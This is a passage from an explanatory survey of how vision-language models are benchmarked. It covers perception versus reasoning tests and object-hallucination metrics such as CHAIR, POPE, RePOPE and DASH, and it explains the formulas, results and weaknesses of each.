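In *Do You See Me*, Kanade and Ganu looked for such cases in 150 puzzles, 15 from MathVista and 135 from LogicVista, a test of logical reasoning about images. They chose puzzles in the style of IQ tests because these use simple shapes and need little outside knowledge. For each puzzle, they wrote a perception question about something relevant to the solution, such as the number of triangles in the figure. They gave each model the puzzle and the perception question separately and asked it to explain its reasoning. Several models solved puzzles but failed the perception questions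 about the same images.

Kanade and Ganu then checked by hand the written reasoning of the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had solved 41% of the puzzles. Among its 62 correct answers, the reasoning contained a perception error in 18 (29%) and was free of errors in only 34 (54.8%). With a sample this small, the true share with perception errors could plausibly be anywhere between 19% and 41%.

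Lucky guesses could account for much of this. If all the puzzles had four options, a score of 41% would mean that the model could solve only 21% of them and had guessed the rest of its correct answers. About half of the correct answers would then be lucky, which is close to the share that contained some kind of error. The written reasoning may also differ from the process that produced the answer. In either case, the final answer is still an unreliable measure of perception, because a lucky answer scores the same as a well-founded one.

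### The generated tests of Do You See Me

The paired puzzles were a preliminary study. For their main benchmark, Kanade and Ganu wrote programs that generate images and therefore know the correct answers. It has 1,758 images and 2,612 questions in seven subtasks, based on categories from human psychology. Models have to:

- count shapes that may overlap;
- count shapes of a given colour;
- read letters against a confusing background;
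- find a matching group of shapes among slightly altered ones;
- answer questions about objects in a grid;
- find a pattern in a noisy background;
- choose the complete version of a partly drawn shape.

Five of the subtasks also have versions with realistic 3D scenes. The programs can adjust the difficulty, for instance by adding shapes or reducing contrast.

Human participants averaged 96.49% on *Do You See Me*, while the best model averaged about 50%. The published version, from March 2026, covers eleven models and reports much the same gap. The gap was smaller on easy items. In finding the matching group of shapes, the stronger commercial models trailed people by 12 points on items that people rated easy and by 45 points on those they rated hard. All models failed completely on letter-reading items of medium difficulty or above.

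As with MME-CC, the scores are low partly because of how the test was designed. Kanade and Ganu set the range of difficulty by finding where GPT-4o began to fail often, so an average of 50% does not mean that models misread half of what they see in ordinary images. The comparison with people is more informative because they answered questions from the same tests, although only seven took part.

Kanade and Ganu trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 67,000 new images of the same kind, which raised its accuracy only from 41% to 52%. They also asked models to redraw each flat image as code before answering, but this generally made results worse because the drawings contained wrong shapes and orientations. Accuracy also fell when objects were about the size of the 14-by-14-pixel patches that the vision encoder processes, which suggests that some of the detail never reached the language model in a usable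 form.

### Separating description from reasoning

In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) kept the puzzles the same but made the images easier to read. They used a family of tests based on ARC, a collection of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. Many researchers treat ARC as a test of abstract reasoning, and have taken the low scores of earlier models as a sign that those models reasoned poorly.

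Wang and colleagues used three simpler benchmarks similar to ARC. Mini-ARC has smaller grids and fewer colours. In Bongard-LOGO, the model sees two sets of line drawings and must decide which set a new drawing belongs to. The drawings in one set share a concept that the other set lacks. In ACRE, the model sees which objects make a board light up and must predict what will happen with a new combination.

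In the normal condition, a model received all the images of a puzzle at once and gave an answer. In the two-stage condition, a model first described each image separately, with instructions to note features such as objects, colours and shapes. It saw only one image at a time, so it could not compare them to look for the rule. A model then received these descriptions along with the original images and gave an answer.

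| Test | Model | Success, images only | Success, with descriptions | Perception errors, images only | Perception errors, with descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | 8.05% | 20.13% | 39 of 44 | 24 of 37 |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | 62.00% | 73.00% | 32 of 38 | 13 of 27 |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | 22.00% | 34.50% | 32 of 38 | 25 of 32 |

Success rates rose by 11 to 12.5 percentage points on all three tests. The gain on ACRE is hard to interpret because each question has three possible answers. If Wang and colleagues scored the questions one by one, 34.5% is close to the score expected from guessing.

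A second experiment on ACRE gave a much clearer result. When LLaVA-1.5 reasoned from descriptions written by GPT-4o, its success rate rose to 82.5%, compared with 93% when GPT-4o did the whole task from the images. Good descriptions removed most of the difference between the two models on this test.

To find out why models failed, Wang and colleagues read the models' written reasoning for 50 puzzles from Mini-ARC, 50 from ACRE and 100 from Bongard-LOGO. They assigned each failure to the first step that went wrong: reading the examples, finding the rule, reading the new image or applying the rule. They estimate that about 80% of failures came from perception. By their counts, the share was 86% for failures with images only and 76% when failures with descriptions were included.

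These figures overstate how many more puzzles the model would have solved with better perception. Each failure is classified by its first wrong step, so it counts as perceptual even if the model would have gone on to make a reasoning error. On Mini-ARC, the descriptions reduced perception errors by 15 but total errors by only 7, because reasoning errors rose by 8. On Bongard-LOGO, perception errors fell by 19 and total errors by 11.

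### Does the description do some of the reasoning?

Wang and colleagues argue that the gains must come from better perception, because the model describes each image in isolation and cannot look for a rule. This is a sensible precaution, but choosing a useful description is already part of solving the puzzle. If a grid contains nine green cells in a block, "nine green cells" and "a green square" are both accurate, but only the second makes it easy to notice that the square has rotated or moved. The instructions to look for objects, colours and shapes favour descriptions like the second.

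The two-stage method also gives the model more text and, in effect, a second look at each image, so some of the improvement could come from the extra computation. A useful control would be to add equally long descriptions that don't mention objects, or to have people write the descriptions.

Results from *MME-CC* suggest that describing the image first helps less with stronger models. When three models had to describe the relevant content before answering, their average scores across seven tasks rose by only 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points, and scores on several tasks fell. Unlike in the two-stage method, each model saw all the images and wrote its description and answer in one reply. The three models also already produced long reasoning before answering, and an analysis of one model's reasoning showed that the model kept returning to the images.

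Grid puzzles allow a more direct test, since a program can turn a coloured grid into exact text. *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (Zhang, Zang and colleagues, 2025) separately tested how well models find a rule and how well they apply it, using puzzles from ARC-AGI, the current name for ARC. In the first test, models worked out the rule from examples shown as either text or images, then always applied it to text. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 42.5% of puzzles when it found the rule from text and 45.5% when it found it from images, while GPT-4o solved 10.5% and 13.5%. In the second test, models received the same written rule and applied it to grids shown as either text or images. The success rate fell from 45.5% with text to 25% with images for o4-mini, and from 13.5% to 6.25% for GPT-4o.

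So these models could still find rules when given images, but producing an exact grid became much harder. This is hard to reconcile with the error counts for Mini-ARC, where 38 of 44 failures began with a misreading of the examples. Perhaps a model can misread a few cells and still see the general pattern. The misreading would then count as the first wrong step even though it did not cause the failure.

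*Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (2026) provides independent evidence that models read grids badly. Models had to copy 15 by 15 grids from images in which the filled cells appeared either as text symbols or as black squares. Scores were 34 to 54 points lower for squares on a measure that penalises both missed and invented cells. The grids had the same content and the task involved no rule, so poor reasoning cannot explain the gap.

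### What later ARC-AGI scores add

According to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-6.2 scores 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3, which consists of small interactive games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* explains that the puzzles in the first two versions are originally lists of integers, and that the coloured grids are a way of displaying them. ARC Prize also tests models that can't take images. A model can therefore score highly on the first two versions without seeing anything, so high scores on them don't show that the perceptual problem is gone.

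The scores partly support Wang and colleagues' argument. Models can now solve nearly all such puzzles as text, which suggests that poor results on the image versions did not reveal a fixed limit on reasoning. But perception was not the only obstacle for older models. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o solved only 8.25% of ARC-AGI puzzles when given the exact grids as text, so the later improvement on text puzzles can't have come from better visual perception.

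A defender of the perceptual explanation could reply that a list of numbers can't be taken in at a glance, as a grid can. Wang and colleagues point out that people also find the puzzles much harder as lists. Format affects models too. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) compares nine text formats and reports that a poor choice lowers performance by about 10%. Exact text removes the perceptual part of the task only if perception means just reading off the colour and position of each cell. Under that definition, GPT-4o's remaining failures were mostly failures of reasoning. The estimate of 80% depends on a broader definition, in which perception also includes grouping cells into objects.

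### When perception looks stronger than cognition

In *Visual Room 2.0*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Wang and colleagues. They wrote six questions for each of 350 posts with images from Reddit forums about sad, happy, humorous and sarcastic subjects. Three questions test perception, from simple attributes to a description of the whole scene. The other three test cognition, from matching text to an image to understanding intentions and social relations. Ten models averaged 79.09% on perception and 71.10% on cognition.

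| | Low level | Middle level | High level | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 85.34% | 82.89% | 69.03% | 79.09% |
| Cognition | 82.25% | 69.90% | 61.15% | 71.10% |

Whether models score higher on perception or cognition depends on which questions go into the average. If the benchmark had contained only high-level perception and low-level cognition questions, the same models would have scored 13 points higher on cognition than on perception. They would have scored 24 points higher on perception if it had contained only low-level perception and high-level cognition questions. The scores don't show which mixture is fair, because naming a colour and recognising sarcasm have no common unit of difficulty.

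Five of the six questions are multiple choice, but high-level perception requires a written description, which counts as correct if its similarity to a reference text exceeds 0.75. Stricter grading may therefore also explain some of the fall from 82.89% to 69.03%.

Li and colleagues also examined the subset of cases in which a model answered all the perception questions correctly. Cognition scores changed by only −0.37 to +1.31 percentage points, and models still failed 28.6% of the cognition questions. They infer that cognition does not causally depend on perception. To support that inference, the perception questions would have to cover the details that each cognition question needs, because a model can identify the colour of a coat and the objects in a room but miss the facial expression that reveals a post's sarcasm. The posts also contain text, which may be enough to answer some cognition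 questions.

In another experiment in the same study, however, most models did better on cognition when they answered the questions in order and could refer to their earlier answers, with gains of up to 15% at the high level. This suggests that perceptual information does help, at least when the model has put it into words.

Both studies can be right about the material they tested. A model can often understand a Reddit photograph even if it misplaces an object, but misreading one cell of a grid puzzle makes its answer wrong. The results also depend on which models are tested. On MME, WeMM did much better on perception than on cognition in 2023, while UniSpark did equally well on both in 2026.

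Human scores can help with such comparisons. A 46-point gap between people and models on the generated images of Do You See Me is easier to interpret than an 8-point gap between two sets of questions that people may not find equally hard. Visual Room 2.0 has no human scores for its perception and cognition questions. Another option is to keep the reasoning task fixed and change only how the model receives the visual information, as the grid experiments did.

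## How CHAIR and POPE measure invented objects

Tests of object hallucination come closer to isolating perception than reasoning benchmarks do. They check whether the objects a model reports are in the image, which takes no calculation and little outside knowledge. CHAIR, from 2018, measures invented objects in a model's captions. POPE, from 2023, consists of yes-or-no questions about single objects. Researchers still use both. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (September 2026) applied them to models that fill in many words at once instead of writing token by token. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used them to test a hallucination detector in *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts*.

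### CHAIR's two formulas

CHAIR stands for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, defined it as two rates, one for objects and one for captions:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

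One example in the CHAIR paper is the caption "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", which a model wrote for a photograph without a bench. A script turns plurals into singulars and uses a list of synonyms to match words to COCO's 80 object classes. Here it finds a person, a cell phone and a bench. One of the three is absent from the photograph, so the object rate is 1/3, or 33%. The only caption contains an invented object, so the caption rate is 100%. If a second caption mentioned two objects that were both present, the object rate for the pair would be 1/5 and the caption rate 1/2.

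The script counts an object as present if COCO's annotators outlined it or if a human-written reference caption mentions it. Rohrbach and colleagues found that CHAIR wrongly reported hallucinations when it used only one of these sources. The annotators outlined dining tables but not coffee tables, though people call both a "table" in captions, and the captions leave out much of what is in a photograph.

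"Object Hallucination in Image Captioning" also looked for the cause of the errors. In one caption, "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", the fork was invented. A separate network that saw only the image predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while another that saw only the preceding words ranked "fork" first. Among the captioning models tested, those that hallucinated more tended to make errors of this second kind, where the preceding words make a word likely regardless of the image.

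CHAIR does not penalise captions for leaving objects out. Rohrbach and colleagues chose this because a caption is a summary and earlier studies had found that human judges care more about correctness than detail. As a result, the caption "A person" would get a perfect score for the photograph of the woman on the phone.

The score also doesn't distinguish between fine categories. According to *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022), the synonym list maps "puppy", "chihuahua" and "poodle" to "dog", so calling a poodle a chihuahua in a caption doesn't count as an error. The score also excludes objects outside the 80 classes, so the invented bird feeder in the sparrow photograph wouldn't affect it.

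### How a prompt can double the score

In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) used CHAIR on five multimodal models with two instructions, "Generate a short caption of the image" and "Provide a brief description of the given image".

| Model | Captions with an invented object, first prompt | Second prompt | Average words, first prompt | Second prompt |
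|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 25.4% | 76.8% | 35.8 | 98.5 |
| LLaVA | 32.7% | 62.7% | 64.3 | 90.7 |
| MultiModal-GPT | 15.0% | 36.2% | 11.6 | 45.7 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 9.5% | 31.5% | 24.7 | 116.2 |
| InstructBLIP | 3.7% | 3.4% | 8.5 | 7.5 |

Both instructions ask for something short, yet LLaVA's rate rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. Some of this is simple arithmetic. If a model invents each object it mentions with probability $h$, independently of the others, a caption that mentions $m$ objects contains at least one invented object with probability

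$$1 - (1-h)^m$$

If each mentioned object independently has a chance $h = 5\%$ of being invented, the chance that a caption contains at least one invented object is 14% with three objects and 40% with ten. A model that mentions more objects per caption will therefore have a higher caption rate even if each mention is equally reliable.

The object rate corrects for the number of mentions, but LLaVA's object rate also rose, from 10.5% to 18.8%. Later parts of a caption seem to be less reliable. *Not Every Mention Is a Claim* (Hsu, Kirtane and Huang, 2026) notes that invented objects tend to come later than real ones. The change of prompt also reversed the order of two models. LLaVA's object rate was slightly lower than MultiModal-GPT's with the first prompt and slightly higher with the second.

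InstructBLIP scored best with both prompts, but its captions were only about eight words long. CHAIR can't show whether the model recognised objects well or stopped before it reached the uncertain ones. Length doesn't fully explain the scores, however, since MiniGPT-4 wrote the longest descriptions with the second prompt and still had the second-lowest hallucination rate.

### Objects that a caption mentions but does not claim to see

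CHAIR has a different problem with newer models, whose captions may mention an object without claiming that it is there. For example, "a bench for people to sit on" doesn't claim that any people are present. Hsu and colleagues call such mentions non-assertive and divide them into four types: purposes, such as the bench being for people to sit on; depictions, such as a painting of a ship; denials, such as "no cars are visible"; and guesses, such as "possibly a remote control".

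One study collected 25,497 object mentions from captions that five models wrote for COCO images. GPT-4o judged from the text alone whether each mention claimed that the object was present, and COCO's labels showed whether it was. Two people checked 250 of the mentions and agreed with GPT-4o on about 91%. CHAIR counted 46% to 54% of the mentions that did not claim the object was present as hallucinations, depending on the model.

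In random captions, LLaVA-1.5 invented 28.2% of the objects it described as present, while four newer models invented 5.7% to 8.9%. Non-assertive mentions rose from 1.3% of all mentions in LLaVA-1.5 to between 4.2% and 5.0% in the newer models. Together these changes make CHAIR less reliable for better models. A rough calculation from the published rates suggests that non-assertive mentions make up only about 2% of what CHAIR flags for LLaVA-1.5, but over a third for LLaVA-OneVision-2, the most accurate of the five. A developer could lower that model's CHAIR score by training it to stop writing "no people are visible", without improving its perception.

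### POPE's questions

Li and colleagues designed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) to avoid depending on the wording and length of captions. They selected 500 COCO images labeled with several objects and wrote six questions for each, all in the form "Is there a chair in the image?" Three of the six name objects that are in the image according to COCO's labels, and the other three name objects that are not. The correct answer is therefore "yes" for half of the 3,000 questions.

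POPE has three versions, which share the images and the "yes" questions but choose the absent objects differently:

- The random version picks any classes that are missing from the image's labels.
- The popular version picks the missing classes that are most frequent in the whole dataset.
- The adversarial version picks the missing classes that most often appear together with the objects in the image.

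Suppose COCO's labels for the sparrow photograph list a bird, a potted plant and a chair. POPE's random version might include a question about a toothbrush, the popular version one about a person, and the adversarial version one about a dining table. None could include a question about a bird feeder, which isn't among COCO's 80 classes.

The harder versions reflect which objects the models had tended to invent in captions. For four of the five models, 42% to 55% of the objects invented in an average image were among COCO's ten most frequent classes. In images with a dining table, 56% to 66% of the invented objects were among the ten classes that most often appear with one.

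### Why always answering "yes" scores 66.7%

POPE's main score is F1, which combines two other measures. Let $TP$ be the number of times a model correctly answers "yes", $FP$ the number of times it answers "yes" although the object is absent, and $FN$ the number of times it answers "no" although the object is present. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

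$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are right, and recall is the share of present objects that the model confirms. The yes-rate is the share of all questions that the model answers with "yes".

A model that always answers "yes" confirms all 1,500 present objects and all 1,500 absent ones. Its precision is 50% and its recall is 100%, so

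$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 1}{0.5 + 1} = 0.667$$

Random guessing gives an F1 of about 50%, and always answering "no" gives zero. On MME, either constant answer scores lower than guessing. On POPE, the constant "yes" scores much higher, and three of the five models from 2023 were close to it. These are the results on the adversarial version:

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Yes-rate |
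|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 50.0% | 50.0% | 100.0% | 66.7% | 100.0% |
| MultiModal-GPT | 50.0% | 50.0% | 100.0% | 66.7% | 100.0% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 50.7% | 50.3% | 99.3% | 66.8% | 98.7% |
| LLaVA | 50.8% | 50.4% | 99.9% | 67.0% | 99.1% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 66.6% | 62.5% | 83.3% | 71.4% | 66.7% |
| InstructBLIP | 74.4% | 67.7% | 93.3% | 78.5% | 69.0% |

MiniGPT-4 was 16 points more accurate than LLaVA but only 4 points better on F1. LLaVA's answers carried almost no information, but a reader who saw its F1 of 67.0% without the yes-rate might have concluded that it recognised most objects.

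LLaVA's habit of saying "yes" to nearly everything also weakens one of the arguments for POPE. To show that POPE is more stable than CHAIR, Li and colleagues tested LLaVA with four wordings of each benchmark's prompt. Its F1 on POPE stayed between 66.7% and 68.7%, while its CHAIR object rate varied from 10.5% to 18.8%. But a model with this habit will score about 66.7% on POPE with any wording, so a model with balanced answers would have made a better test.

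Stronger evidence shows that models' POPE answers match what they say in captions. InstructBLIP answered "yes" when asked about each of the 664 objects in its captions, and MiniGPT-4 did so for 961 of the 1,034 in its own. The two models' captions almost never mentioned objects to which they answered "no". This check doesn't cover cases where a model wrongly says "yes" to an object it would never have mentioned in a caption.

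### When caution lowers the score

Newer models can err in the other direction, by failing to confirm objects that are present. *Revisit What You See* (2025) reports that LLaVA-1.5 had a precision of 89.5% and an F1 of 89.0% on the random version, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a precision of 99.7% but an F1 of only 81.1%. These figures imply that LLaVA-1.5 said "yes" to about 10% of the absent objects and Qwen2.5-VL to about 0.2%. Qwen2.5-VL's F1 was lower because it confirmed only about 68% of the objects that COCO lists as present.

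This ranking is backwards as a measure of invented objects. In the captions that Hsu and colleagues studied, 6.6% of the objects Qwen2.5-VL-7B mentioned were invented, compared with 28.2% for LLaVA-1.5. F1 also penalises omissions, which CHAIR ignores, so an F1 score alone can't show whether a model invents objects or misses them. Precision and the yes-rate are therefore more useful than F1 for judging hallucination, though many papers report only F1 or accuracy.

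The objects that Qwen2.5-VL "missed" may not all have been there, either.

### RePOPE and the errors in COCO's labels

In *RePOPE* (2025), Neuhaus and Hein checked POPE's labels. Two people looked at all 500 images and decided together whether each object was visible, not visible or ambiguous.

| POPE's label | Version | Label correct | Label wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | All three | 76.9% | 9.3% | 13.8% |
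| No | Random | 98.4% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| No | Popular | 93.0% | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| No | Adversarial | 90.5% | 2.2% | 7.3% |
| No | Average | 94.0% | 1.7% | 4.3% |

Most of the wrong "yes" labels came from COCO's annotators confusing similar or related objects. They had labelled a scooter as a motorcycle, a mouse and keyboard as a laptop, parsley as broccoli, and a kite over someone's shoulder as an umbrella. Wrong "no" labels came from details the annotators had overlooked, such as a person behind glass or a strip of carrot in coleslaw. The ambiguous cases depend on definitions. COCO's labels are inconsistent about whether a teddy bear is a bear and whether an airport vehicle is a car.

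Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous questions and scored 17 models again. The table gives the average F1 over the three versions for some of the models whose results changed most.

| Model | POPE rank | POPE F1 | RePOPE rank | RePOPE F1 | Yes-rate on POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 1 | 90.1% | 10 | 91.3% | 54.0% |
| Ovis2-4B | 3 | 89.9% | 1 | 94.2% | 46.0% |
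| InternVL2.5-8B | 4 | 89.7% | 12 | 91.1% | 52.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama | 7 | 89.3% | 16 | 89.8% | 52.2% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 12 | 88.7% | 2 | 94.1% | 43.7% |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 14 | 87.4% | 4 | 92.9% | 41.2% |

The models that fell had said "yes" more often than those that rose. With POPE's labels, Ovis2-4B missed 206 present objects and InternVL2.5-26B only 98. With corrected labels, the figures were 56 and 12, so Ovis2-4B's disadvantage shrank from 108 objects to 44. Most of its apparent misses had been correct "no" answers or unclear cases, while some of InternVL2.5-26B's "yes" answers had counted as correct only because the labels were wrong. Ovis2-4B's advantage on absent objects hardly changed. It wrongly confirmed about 84 of them on average, while InternVL2.5-26B confirmed about 215.

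This effect is clearest on the random version, where InternVL2.5-26B had the highest F1, 94.7%. It answered "yes" for 1,402 of the 1,500 objects that POPE lists as present. Only about 1,360 of those 1,500 labels were right or debatable, so the model must have agreed with at least 40 wrong ones. It may have made the same mistakes as the annotators or learned COCO's labelling habits in training. After the correction, false detections on the random version roughly doubled for most of the 17 models.

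The error rates also suggest how high a score on POPE can meaningfully go. Imagine a model that agrees with Neuhaus and Hein on every clear case. If it said "no" to every ambiguous object, its average accuracy with POPE's labels would be

$$\frac{76.9\% + 98.3\%}{2} = 87.6\%$$

POPE's labels hardly distinguish the 17 real models from a hypothetical model that makes no clear mistakes. That model would score about 92.4% on POPE if it said "yes" to every ambiguous object, and the real models scored between 87.1% and 90.5%. The real models did make errors, since their accuracies on RePOPE's labels ranged from 88.2% to 94.9%.

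RePOPE corrects POPE's labels but doesn't make the questions harder. Neuhaus and Hein point out that many models still get over 90% right on both present and absent objects, and they recommend adding a test with more difficult absent objects.

### How DASH searches for false detections

*DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) starts with an object and searches for photographs that would make a model falsely report it, rather than asking about absent objects in a fixed set of photographs. The search covered 380 object classes and runs without human labels.

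For each object class, a language model writes 50 descriptions of scenes that people associate with the object but that don't contain it. For a fire engine, one might describe a fire station with bright red doors. One variant of DASH uses these descriptions directly as search queries.

The other variant turns each description into a picture with an image generator and adjusts the generator's inputs to mislead the model under test. If $p_{\text{yes}}$ is the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether it can see the object, and $p_{\text{det}}$ is the confidence of a separate object detector that the object is there, the adjustment minimises

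$$L = -\log p_{\text{yes}} - \log(1 - p_{\text{det}})$$

The first term falls as the model's confidence that the object is present rises. The second term rises when the detector finds the object, which keeps the generator from simply drawing it.

DASH uses the generated pictures only as queries. For each one, it retrieves the 20 most similar real images from ReLAION-5B, a collection of billions of web images. It keeps an image if the detector finds no sign of the object but the model still answers "yes". It then retrieves 50 neighbours of each remaining image, filters them in the same way and groups those that pass into clusters. A large cluster shows that the model fails on a whole kind of image, not just on one odd photograph.

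Augustin and colleagues applied DASH to PaliGemma and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT and found over 19,000 clusters containing about 950,000 images. Some confusions make sense, such as when PaliGemma wrongly detected a ptarmigan, a mountain bird, in photographs of empty mountainsides, and a cello in sheet music. Others are harder to explain, such as a leopard in pictures of beads, an apple in colourful Wellington boots, and a sausage in baobab trees. The second variant of DASH found more of these unexpected cases because its queries could move far from the original descriptions.

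Many images also misled models that were not used in the search. The share ranged from 11% for Llama 3.2-VL to 60% for a model with a CLIP encoder. The same model with a SigLIP encoder was misled by only 43%, but it also recognised fewer of the objects that were present (77% versus 83%). Part of the difference may therefore be that the CLIP version answers "yes" more readily.

### Why the DASH team calls POPE saturated

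Augustin and colleagues found that models make few false detections on POPE, and that many of the detections counted as false are correct or ambiguous. PaliGemma said "yes" to 137 of the 4,500 questions whose answer is "no" according to COCO. When the team checked the images, 35 contained the object and 31 were ambiguous, which leaves 71 clear errors, or 1.6% of the questions. In a sample of DASH's images for PaliGemma, which no human had labelled, the same check found the object in only 5.2% of images and an ambiguous case in 7.8%.

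Augustin and colleagues then built a harder benchmark, DASH-B, from images that had misled both Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama 3.2-VL. Two people confirmed that the object was absent from each of these images. The final set has 2,682 images covering 70 objects, half with the object and half without. When the object was absent, PaliGemma2-3B was right 97.3% of the time on POPE but only 40.9% on DASH-B. Ovis2-8B scored 94.9% on POPE and 44.8% on DASH-B.

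These low scores show that a model can be nearly faultless on POPE and still make the same mistake on whole families of images. They don't show how often models invent objects in ordinary use, because DASH-B consists of failures that the team searched for among billions of images, and an image qualified only if it misled two strong models. When the team trained PaliGemma on images from DASH, its accuracy on DASH-B rose by 11.6 points but its accuracy on POPE fell from 87.2% to 86.4%, so a developer who relied on POPE would have judged the training harmful.

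GPT-4o-mini did best on DASH-B, scoring 86.3% overall and 77.0% on absent objects. On POPE it scored 84.2%, below the much weaker PaliGemma. It gave valid replies for only 77.5% of POPE's images, which lowered its score.

### Scores from 2026

*FINER* (2026) reports accuracy on all three benchmarks for the same models, which makes a direct comparison possible.

| Model | POPE | RePOPE | DASH-B |
|---|---|---|---|
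| InternVL-3.5-14B | 89.5% | 91.8% | 55.8% |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | 88.6% | 91.5% | 68.3% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 88.2% | 92.3% | 58.0% |
| OmniLMM-12B | 88.0% | 93.8% | 79.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.4% | 92.4% | 74.6% |

The model that leads on POPE comes last on DASH-B, and the two models that score lowest on POPE score highest on DASH-B. RePOPE's ranking is much closer to DASH-B's, with OmniLMM first and Qwen2.5-VL second on both. Five models are too few to establish a general pattern, but the result is what one would expect if POPE's wrong "yes" labels raise the scores of models that answer "yes" too often.

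As of November 2026, even a very small model does well on POPE. In *SpecLook*, Ding and Zhang (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-2B, a model with two billion parameters, and measured accuracies of 92.1%, 89.1% and 87.6% on POPE's three versions. All three fall within the range expected under POPE's labels for a model that makes no clear mistakes. Ding and Zhang also checked 234 confident answers that POPE counts as wrong. According to RePOPE's labels, 137 are right and 41 concern ambiguous objects, so fewer than a quarter are clear errors.

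Ding and Zhang's results also show that POPE can still detect some large effects. DeepEyes-7B, a model that can zoom in on parts of an image, scored 87.3% on the adversarial version without its zoom tool and 81.8% with it. Ding and Zhang observe that zoomed views tend to make models report objects that are not in the image.

### A recognition test with 80 names

POPE tests object recognition, although surveys list it under hallucination. To answer "Is there a chair in the image?", a model must recognise whether a chair is present. Li and colleagues, who introduced POPE, describe it as a binary classification task. The claim that popular benchmarks leave out object recognition is therefore wrong about POPE, as it is about MME.

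POPE tests only a narrow part of that ability. As on MME, the question always supplies the name, so a high score doesn't show that a model could find the right name among many. The classes are also broad, so the most specific question POPE could ask about the two tree sparrows is whether there is a bird. Even the adversarial version doesn't test fine distinctions, because it selects absent objects that often appear with the ones in the image, not objects that look like them. A dining table is a likely choice for a photograph with chairs, but the two are easy to tell apart.

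The 80 classes are also common objects. Augustin and colleagues found that false detections were easier to provoke for objects that were rarer in a large image collection. They attribute the ptarmigan error to PaliGemma having learned a false meaning of the word, since several mountains and ridges are named after the bird. The error is as much a misclassification as a hallucination, and a benchmark limited to "bird" cannot detect it.

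## Wider tests of hallucination and how reliable they are

CHAIR and POPE check only whether an object exists. A model could do well on both and still describe the two sparrows as blue, or as flying when they are sitting on the flowerpot. Later benchmarks also test for such errors, and some are designed to identify their causes.

### Attributes and relations in H-POPE and AMBER

*H-POPE* (Pham and Schott, 2024) extends POPE to attributes. For each COCO image, a model answers two yes-or-no questions about whether objects are present and four about the colour, material or shape of an object that is there. The main score is accuracy. In one published example, a model answered five questions about a fence. It correctly confirmed that there was a fence, that it was metal and that it was not wooden, but it wrongly called the fence black. When asked whether the fence was iron, it answered "No, the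 fence in the image is made of metal." The labels list both iron and metal, so this answer was also marked wrong, though the model may have recognised the material and treated the two words as alternatives.

To make the questions harder, Pham and Schott took false attributes from other objects in the same image. If a photograph shows a green tree and a road sign, the question might be whether the sign is green. Only InstructBLIP did clearly worse on this version, though Pham and Schott describe it as the hardest. The other two models did about the same on it as on a version with attributes that often occur together.

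When the false answers were chosen at random, InstructBLIP was right on 86% of existence questions and 72% of attribute questions, and LLaVA was right on 81% and 67%. The models' bias also varied with the type of question, with mPLUG-Owl answering "yes" to 93% of the existence questions but only 45% of the attribute questions.

*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also covers relations. It has 1,004 images, annotated with 337 kinds of object compared with COCO's 80, and 14,216 yes-or-no questions. For a photograph of a dog lying down, the annotators recorded "lie" as the true action and "run" as a false one. The model has to answer "Does the dog lie in this image?" and "Does the dog run in this image?" The relation questions ask only whether two objects are in direct contact, so they don't test whether a model can tell left from right or front from behind.

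GPT-4V, the best of nine models tested in 2023, was 89.6% accurate on existence, 80.4% on attributes and 84.0% on relations. The other eight scored between 59% and 74% on relations.

AMBER's F1 score has the opposite weakness to POPE's, because it measures how well a model gives "no" answers. Every existence question has the correct answer "no", and the published scores imply that this is true of about 66% of all the questions. A model that always answered "no" would therefore have a precision of 66% and a recall of 100%, which gives

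$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.66 \times 1}{0.66 + 1} \approx 0.80$$

Six of the nine models scored lower than that.

### Three causes of the same wrong answer

Suppose someone asks a model "What colour is the bird feeder?" about the sparrow photograph, which contains no feeder, and it answers "red". The model may have mistaken the red flowerpot for a feeder. It may have ignored the image and relied on what is usual in pictures of garden birds. Or it may have detected no feeder but still accepted the question's false premise and given the colour of the nearest object.

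The answer is the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. A model that misreads the image needs better vision, while one that accepts false premises may see well enough but need training to challenge a question. Researchers can't identify the cause from a single question, so they have to change either the image or the question, keep the other fixed, and see whether the answer changes.

### Edited images in HallusionBench

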